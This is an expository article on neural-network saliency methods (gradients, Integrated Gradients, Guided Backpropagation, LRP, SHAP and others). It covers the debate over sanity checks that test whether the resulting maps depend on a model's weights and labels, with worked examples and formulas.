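# Criticisms of saliency methods and the fairness of the tests behind them

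## How saliency methods score an input, and why the scores are hard to check

A saliency method scores each feature of an input by its importance to a model's output. The models are mostly neural networks. When the network classifies images, the features are usually pixels, and the scores for one image, drawn as a heatmap, make up its saliency map. When the network handles text, the features are words or pieces of words. Many papers call these methods "attribution methods" instead. Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a prediction of where people will look in a scene, which is a separate subject.

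Saliency maps attract interest because nobody can read the reason for a prediction off a network's millions of weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists debugging, detecting bias and settling responsibility after a failure among the benefits of explanation methods. Debugging matters most where a model has learned a spurious correlation from its training data. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where a map of the decisive region could help a doctor understand the model's strengths and weaknesses. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early use of saliency maps to outline objects for an entry in that year's ImageNet localisation contest. The network had been trained only on image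 labels, without boxes around objects. Its top-five error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was not restricted in this way.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes recent work adapting the same families of methods to language models that generate text, where the output to explain is a string of words rather than a single class.

A saliency map is only useful for debugging, or to the doctor, if it describes the model accurately. Since 2017, a series of papers has reported that popular methods fail to do this, and other papers have replied that the tests were flawed. Following the dispute requires knowing what each method computes.

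### Methods that pass derivatives back through the network

Let x be the input, xᵢ its i-th feature, and f(x) the output of interest, usually the network's score for one class. Gradient-based methods compute saliency scores from derivatives, or modified derivatives, of f.

The gradient itself is the simplest:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by analogy with a linear model, whose weights show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. They took the absolute values of the gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

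Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score estimates how much the output would change if feature i were set to zero, as Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues explained in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016).

Both scores can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is Integrated Gradients:

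scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score for feature i is the average gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to x, times the change in feature i from x′ to x. In the flat example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the change is 2, so x receives the full credit of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). The reference is often a black image for images and an embedding of zeros for text, and this choice affects the scores. With a black reference, a black pixel doesn't change along the line, so it scores zero whatever its role in the prediction.

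Guided Backpropagation changes how the derivative passes through a ReLU, the unit that outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If g is the signal arriving at the unit on the way back from the output, the signal that continues is

g · [z > 0] · [g > 0]

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The ordinary gradient applies only the first bracket; Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative signal. Dropping negative contributions may reduce noise and make some maps easier to look at, according to the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021).

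Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each learned filter produces a feature map Aₖ, a small grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position:

score(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

Grad-CAM gives a region a high score if the filters active there raise the class score on average. The grid of scores is much coarser than the image, so software stretches it to full size. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

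SmoothGrad averages the maps of N copies of the input, each with fresh random noise εₙ:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₙ)

The score is the model's gradient with respect to a feature, averaged over points near the input. One variant averages the gradient's absolute values instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

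Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it up layer by layer:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ, which the rule splits among the units feeding into it in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is unit i's activation times the weight connecting it to j. Practical versions modify the rule, for instance by adding a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, provided that bias terms are allowed to absorb part of the relevance.

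### Methods that alter the input and record the output

Perturbation-based methods change parts of the input, run the model again, and compare the outputs, so they need no derivatives. Each needs a replacement value for the part it removes, such as zero, the mean colour, a blur or noise.

Occlusion is the most direct. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it on image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one portion of the image at a time:

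score of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

A patch's score is the drop in output when that patch is removed. Patch size affects the result. Among the maps that Ancona and colleagues made with grey squares, only those made with larger squares focused on the main subject of the picture.

RISE covers the input with many random masks. With zᵢ = 1 if feature i stays visible and 0 if not, and p the probability that a feature stays visible,

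scoreᵢ = (1/(N·p)) · Σₙ f(x under mask n) · zᵢ(mask n)

The score is the average output over the masks that leave feature i in view.

LIME also samples masks, but it fits a simple model g, typically linear with few terms, to the outputs:

choose g to minimise Σ over masks of π(z) · (f(x under z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

π(z) gives more weight to masks close to the original input, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in g. Each feature's score is its coefficient in g, a linear model that approximates the original model near x.

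SHAP takes its formula from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With d features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present,

scoreᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output when feature i is added, with the features added in random order. Calculating it exactly requires all 2ᵈ sets of the d features, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use a sample of the sets. KernelSHAP does this by running LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights. The user still has to decide what v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, means for a network that always needs a complete input.

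### One linear model, two rankings

Saliency methods can disagree even on a simple linear function. For example, f(x) = x1 + 3·x2 outputs 9 at x = (6, 1). The gradient is (1, 3), so x2 ranks first. Gradient times input is (6 · 1, 1 · 3) = (6, 3), so x1 ranks first. Occlusion by zero also ranks x1 first, because setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 9 to 3, a drop of 6, while setting x2 to zero lowers it to 6, a drop of 3.

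| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, LRP | 6 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (5, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion, SHAP, and LIME without a penalty, all with zero as replacement | 6 | 3 |
| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 7.5 | 6 |

Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no row because the model contains neither a ReLU nor a convolutional layer. Several of the other methods agree because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and one-feature occlusion all give the same scores on a linear model when zero is the reference. The two rows for Integrated Gradients show that changing only the reference can reverse the order.

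The model is fully known, and both rankings are correct. The gradient measures how much one more unit of each feature would add to the output. Gradient times input and occlusion measure how much each feature contributes at its present value, compared with zero. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and that someone holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The next dollar should go into the second, even though the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes calling what the gradient measures "sensitivity" and what the other two methods measure "saliency". The wider literature calls both saliency, and much of the confusion over which method is "correct" comes from this shared name.

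Most studies measure how well two maps agree with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the features and ignores the size of their scores. The usual choice, Spearman's correlation, ranges from 1 when both maps put the features in the same order to −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and is about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For n features without ties, it equals 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. In the example above, the correlation between the gradient and gradient times input is −1.

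The rank correlation between two saliency maps can depend on whether the scores keep their signs. The maps (5, 1, −3) and (−5, −1, 3) have a rank correlation of −1, but taking absolute values changes it to 1 because each feature's score has the same magnitude in both maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore reported rank correlations with and without absolute values.

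On real models, different saliency methods often agree poorly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. They rightly add that this is weak evidence against any of the six. Methods that compute different quantities can be expected to differ, and a low correlation is evidence of an error only when the methods use the same reference, replacement values and target output.

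### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, or on plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many authors conflate the two or never say which one they are evaluating. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

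A saliency map can help people do a task even if it is wrong about what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, but the maps would still be false accounts of what the model used. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps a user reach a goal, as a third quality beside the other two.

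Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. As Ancona and colleagues point out, people favour maps that fit their expectations, and so penalise a method that correctly shows a model doing something strange. A map may also look convincing just because it traces the object's outlines, which an edge detector does without any model.

### Why there is usually no right answer to compare with

Saliency maps are hard to test against a known answer because researchers rarely know which pixels a network relied on. If they did, they would not need the map. Human annotations are not a substitute, because they mark what a model ought to use, while a saliency method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the surroundings may contribute even to a correct prediction, and their map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf. A test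 that counts only pixels inside a box around the butterfly would penalize the method for highlighting the leaf, even though the network may have used it.

The map alone can't show whether the model relied on the leaf or the method wrongly highlighted it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every experimental test they could think of failed to distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sensible method should have. One is that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

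Axioms rule out some methods but don't determine which of the rest is best. The same paper considers min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller value along the path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half because neither raises the output without the other. Both sets of scores add up to 1, the total change in the output, and the paper acknowledges that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective".

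Another difficulty with altering the input to see what happens is that the altered input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. The model's output may then reveal little about its normal behaviour. If the class score collapses after a thousand scattered pixels in a photograph are painted black, those pixels may have been important, or the network may simply not have been trained on such pictures.

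Suppose that, in the linear example, x1 and x2 were equal throughout the training data. Then x1 + 3·x2, 2·x1 + 2·x2 and 4·x1 would give identical outputs on all realistic inputs. At (1, 1), however, occlusion by zero scores them (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Each pair of scores is accurate for its formula, but the pairs differ only because the formulas give different outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Training leaves a deep network's behaviour at such points largely unconstrained. This problem affects both perturbation-based methods and the many tests that remove features.

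### What the tests check instead

Researchers have no known correct map to compare against, so they test for properties they believe a faithful map should have. Each test is only as good as that belief. Jacovi and Goldberg identify some of the underlying assumptions, including that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs that lead to similar decisions, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The second assumption is false for most deep networks. They also warn against labeling a method as simply faithful or unfaithful. Because a map simplifies the model, a determined critic can always find an input on which the map does not match the model. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

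The tests in dispute are of these kinds:

- In randomization tests, researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, or train it on shuffled labels, and check that the map changes.
- In deletion and insertion tests, they remove or restore features in order of saliency and follow the model's output.
- In remove-and-retrain tests, they take the top-ranked features out of every image, train a new model on what is left, and measure the loss of accuracy.
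- In stability tests, they make a change that should not matter, such as a tiny alteration of the input, and check that the map stays the same.
- In known-answer tests, they construct the data or the model so that they can say in advance which features the model must be using.
- In checks on the tests themselves, they ask whether a ranking of methods survives a change of images, of metric or of model.

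## Randomizing the weights or the labels: the test that faulted Guided Backpropagation

A network's predictions depend on the weights it learned, so a map that explains a prediction should depend on them too. Adebayo and colleagues built both of their 2018 sanity checks on this idea, one randomizing the weights and the other the labels. If randomizing either one leaves a map unchanged, the map contains little or nothing about what the network learned.

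### Overwriting the weights

Much of the evidence comes from Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues used a widely distributed copy with a top-five accuracy of 93.9%. They also trained two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

In the cascading version of the test, they re-initialized the layers one at a time, starting with the output layer, and recomputed the maps after each step until every weight was random. Inception v3 took 17 steps because they treated each block of layers as one. In the independent version, they re-initialized a single layer and left the rest as trained, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and uniform random weights gave the same results.

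They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, with and without absolute values. The third was SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch. The fourth was a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize edge directions in each part of an image. They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs. As a baseline for no similarity, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

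The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any of the networks, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. In one example, they used a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays and made Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray with the trained weights and with entirely random ones. The two maps are practically indistinguishable.

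Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the gradient did. On Inception v3, SSIM stayed about as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, and smooth maps can resemble each other patch by patch even when their peaks are in different places.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

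Both methods multiply something by the pixel's value, which explains the split. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.01. If the gradient at the first pixel changes from 0.5 to −0.4, its score changes from 0.45 to −0.36. The sign flips, but the pixel still stands out, while the second pixel scores close to zero under either gradient. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that this can happen without a network by multiplying an ImageNet photograph by two unrelated random vectors. The two products still resembled each other. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes the same effect on VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, where gradient times input shows a bird whichever layer is random. With CGI, the paper's alternative method, the bird disappears when any layer is random.

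Whether Integrated Gradients fails therefore depends on whether the sign of a score matters, a point critics raised almost at once. An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had concluded more broadly that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. It used only rank correlation, on 200 images per dataset. After Sundararajan and Taly objected, the group published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which adds the other measures and separates the methods that fail from those that don't.

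### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. A network trained on such data cannot learn what a 3 looks like and can only memorize which label goes with which image. They trained the small networks to match the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

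"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses CT scans to explain the purpose of randomizing the labels. Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to scans at random, trains a model on them, and gets the same saliency maps as from a model trained on the correct diagnoses. Then the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected regions. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept one as an explanation. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores switched sign, but the shape of the digit remained. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, so any product with it is also zero.

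### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in a picture, and its output doesn't depend on a network's weights or labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some strikingly similar. When they multiplied a photograph by its edge map, the result looked much like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

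The resemblance matters because a bird's outline looks like a convincing explanation whether or not the classifier used it. An edge detector would highlight that outline even if the classifier relied on the branch under the bird.

The paper therefore argues more generally that if a map stays the same when the model changes, nobody can use it to find out anything that depends on the model. For example, such a map can't help with debugging, because it looks the same for a working network and a broken one. Likewise, a map that stays the same when the labels change can't help anyone find odd examples in the data or learn how inputs relate to outputs.

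A map that ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, which can be informative even when the weights are random. In their earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues cite a finding that a simple classifier trained on the features of a random convolutional network had an error rate of only 2% on MNIST. They allow that maps that ignore the weights may be useful for tasks where the architecture alone is informative enough.

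They also worked out why convolution favours edges. Take a network with one 3×3 filter w, which slides over a greyscale image, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are added up to give f(x). Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ, with k and m each running over −1, 0 and 1

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient depends on the picture only through which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score. The plain gradient thus traces edges in this tiny network too, although it passes the randomization tests on large ones. A map that shows edges has not failed for that reason alone. It fails if the edges stay the same when the model changes.

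### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already proved, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, that in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The plain gradient in the same network is approximately random noise.

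The proof depends on the two brackets in the formula for Guided Backpropagation, [z > 0] and [g > 0]. For a small patch y of the image, the first bracket keeps only the filters that respond positively to y. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones kept all lie on the same side as y, so their average points along y. The second bracket keeps only the filters with a positive connection to the output, so their contributions add up. The sum therefore reproduces the patch, and together the patches reproduce the image. The ordinary gradient lacks the second bracket, so about half of the filters it adds have positive weights and half have negative ones. The patch cancels out, leaving noise.

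A two-pixel patch shows this. Let the patch be y = (2, 0), and let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each present twice, once with output weight +1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to y. The gradient adds and subtracts each of these filters, giving (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation keeps only the copies with weight +1, so it gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch.

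Small filters make the effect practical. Nie and colleagues estimate that reproducing a patch with an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of a thousand filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network needs far more hidden units because each one takes the entire image as input. They found that even 70,000 such units gave a worse picture than 64 filters in a convolutional network. DeconvNet, an older method that applies only the second bracket, produces noise in the simple random network but redraws the image once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window.

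Trained weights are not random, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The paper argues that training turns the image copy into a filtered copy. Filters in a trained first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers remove more of the background. What remains is the same for every class, because the backward signals from different units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, produce nearly identical pictures. This last step is weaker than the theorem because it rests on an observation about the trained weights, illustrated with two randomly chosen units.

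Their experiments support it, though. They chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, in both trained and random versions of VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map remained almost the same.

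One result from Nie and colleagues conflicts with the strongest form of Adebayo and colleagues' verdict. When they randomized only the fully connected layers of VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. In an entirely random network, it reproduced every detail of the image, including background that the trained network filters out. The map therefore depends on some learned weights, mainly those in the early convolutional layers. Guided Backpropagation is also not quite an edge detector, since its map left out parts of the background that a simple vertical-edge detector marked.

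*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the conflict to a confirmed bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged when the early layers were randomized. The corrected finding is that Guided Backpropagation's maps don't depend on the later layers, which is still a serious fault because those layers decide which class the network predicts. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up to the sanity checks, makes this narrower claim, reporting that on VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation and several related methods are invariant to the weights of the higher layers.

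### How other backward passes lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues also found that the problem extends beyond Guided Backpropagation. They ran the cascading test on a range of methods that replace the ordinary derivative with their own rule. The methods that failed included Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and the popular variants of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions separately.

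For the variants that use only positive contributions, they proved why. The rule is the LRP rule with the negative contributions set to zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₘ zₘⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ⁺ = max(0, zᵢⱼ)

For each layer, the fractions in brackets form a matrix without negative entries. The whole map is then a product

map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

in which Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the image, and v contains the score of the class to explain and zeros elsewhere. They proved that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the chain gets longer. A rank-one matrix has the form c·γᵀ, and multiplying it by any v gives c times a single number. Changing the class changes v, and with it the number, but the pattern c stays the same. Since software rescales maps before showing them, the user sees the same picture for every class.

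The reason is that mixing with positive weights can only bring distributions of relevance closer together. Suppose each layer has two units. At every step, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows the relevance at each layer for two starting points, which stand for two different classes.

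| Layers passed | Class A: all relevance starts on the first unit | Class B: all relevance starts on the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After four layers the two classes have almost the same relevance scores, though they started with nothing in common. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as a single-pixel one. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the computer's numerical precision.

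Real convolutional layers slow this down, because a small filter mixes only nearby positions. The pattern of fine detail may then be fixed at each position while its overall strength still varies across the image. To measure the loss in practice, Sixt and colleagues fed two random relevance vectors into the top of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and tracked the angle between the vectors on the way down. Nearly all the modified rules they tested brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In the small network, with only six layers, the positive-only rule reached more than 0.999999.

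The methods that converge also produced nearly the same map regardless of the class. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP map for "Persian cat" was nearly identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel".

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that did not converge. It passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. The two can still mix at each linear layer, where a negative weight turns negative relevance above into positive relevance below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, as their theory predicts. The basic LRP rule also keeps its negative terms and does not converge, as expected, since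 it matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. But a small share of negative terms is not enough to prevent convergence, which still occurred with the common setting that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1.

The theorem about chains of matrices doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, because discarding negative signals makes its backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues instead refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* (2020) attributes the insensitivity of LRP, Excitation Backpropagation, RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation to the same step, passing back only positive information.

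Other researchers had noticed that some of these methods give nearly the same map for every class, and had proposed repairs. One repair uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a modified rule in the convolutional layers. Another subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues tested the first repair on VGG-16 and found that changing the weights did change the maps, but mostly by making some regions stronger and others weaker, while the fine detail within them stayed the same. They concluded that neither repair removes the convergence.

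*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticizes such theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. It proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision, not importance scores for the inputs. It also notes that modified backward passes have helped to detect spurious correlations. This is compatible with the proofs, since a spurious cue can be a local texture or shape that the early layers pick up. Sixt and colleagues similarly concede that local detail may suffice for brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole brain and little in the image is evidence against it.

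### A necessary condition

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the cascading test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Failing it counts against a method for any task that depends on the randomized weights. Passing it shows only that the map responds to the weights, not that the map is correct. For example, a program that generated random noise using the network's weights as the seed would pass perfectly, even though its maps would explain nothing, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map.

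The test can't rank the methods that pass. If one map has a correlation of 0.1 with the original after randomization and another has 0.3, the first isn't necessarily more faithful. A trained network and a random one may both respond strongly to the same bright object, so nobody knows how similar faithful maps of the two should be. The measured similarity also depends on the measure used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which uses the cascading test to routinely check a new image classifier, reports more similarity by absolute Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of scores, than by absolute rank correlation.

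A saliency map that changes when a network's weights are broken may still not help people notice the problem. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* found that study participants readily rejected a network with a re-initialized top layer, but because the labels it predicted were wrong and rarely because of its saliency maps.

In their 2026 survey of failures, Sarpong and Commey still cite Guided Backpropagation as the example of a method that fails the sanity checks because it modifies the backward pass. The wider conclusions drawn from the checks are more open to dispute. Critics have questioned how the test treats signs, noise and the order of layers, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments.

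## Signs, blank pixels and the choice of task in the randomization test

The earliest reply to the randomization test came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, one of the methods the test had put in doubt. Their paper, *A Note About*, answered the workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues had reported that trained networks and networks with random weights produce similar maps. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST digits, they traced the similarity to two choices in that analysis, taking the absolute values of the scores and counting pixels that score zero under any network.

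### How shared zeros raise a rank correlation

With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the model's weights. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same image share all those zeros. Taking absolute values makes every other score positive, which puts the shared zeros at the bottom of both rankings and raises the rank correlation between the maps.

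Take an image of ten pixels, eight of them black and two on the stroke of a digit. Suppose the trained network gives the stroke pixels scores of 1 and 2, and the randomized network gives them −2 and 1. After taking absolute values, the scores are (1, 2) and (2, 1), with eight zeros in each map. Tied scores share the average of their ranks, so each zero has rank 4.5, while the stroke pixels have ranks 9 and 10 in one map and 10 and 9 in the other. With ties, Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The mean rank is 5.5, which gives

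(8 · 1² + 2 · 3.5 · 4.5) / (8 · 1² + 3.5² + 4.5²) = 39.5 / 40.5 ≈ 0.98

The maps disagree about the order of the only two pixels that could differ, and the correlation is still almost perfect. Other ways of comparing the same two maps give very different results:

| Scores | Pixels counted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | All ten | 0.98 |
| Absolute values | The two stroke pixels | −1 |
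| Signed | All ten | 0.11 |

For long maps, if a share p of the pixels are zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and in unrelated orders, the expected correlation is about 3p / (1 + p + p²). That is 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. In a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, two random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, had a correlation of more than 0.8 when half of their entries were shared zeros. Shared zeros explain why the workshop paper found correlations near 1 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST however much of the network its authors randomized.

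Sundararajan and Taly then counted only the pixels that differ from the reference, using a convolutional network with three hidden layers and averaging over 50 digits. The correlation between absolute scores now dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, but levelled off near 0.4 instead of reaching zero. They attribute the remaining correlation to the factor x in the formula, which is the same in both maps even when the gradient is effectively random. When they multiplied digits by random numbers and compared the products, the average correlation was 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

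The plateau supports two conclusions. The gradient part of Integrated Gradients evidently does depend on the weights, since maps from the randomized network were about as unlike the originals as they could be when both are multiplied by the same digit. But a correlation of 0.4 from the image alone also means that a good deal of every such map comes from the image and has nothing to do with the model. On ImageNet, shared zeros cannot explain the high absolute correlations, because photographs have few pixels that exactly match the reference, but the factor x probably can.

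### What the reply left open

Using absolute values affects the pictures as well as the correlations. A heatmap of absolute scores gives the same colour to a pixel that raised the class score and a pixel that lowered it. Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores separately. In their pictures, parts of an 8 flip from positive to negative as the randomization proceeds, and highlighting that at first covered entire strokes becomes disjointed.

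They also point out that stretching each map to the full range of brightness hides the overall size of its scores. The sum of the scores, which tracks the network's output, approached zero as they randomized more layers, so the maps would have faded without the stretching. The fading is weaker evidence than the changes of sign, because they drew the new weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small tend to shrink a network's outputs anyway. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues accept that rescaling hides the sum but argue that this does not change how people perceive the maps.

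In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients, and only on MNIST, though they thought the same problems would probably arise elsewhere. They say they have not shown that any saliency method is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper did not show the methods to be untrustworthy. They also concede that people look at pictures, not correlations, and that researchers still need to find out how viewers interpret the difference between a trained network's map and a random one's.

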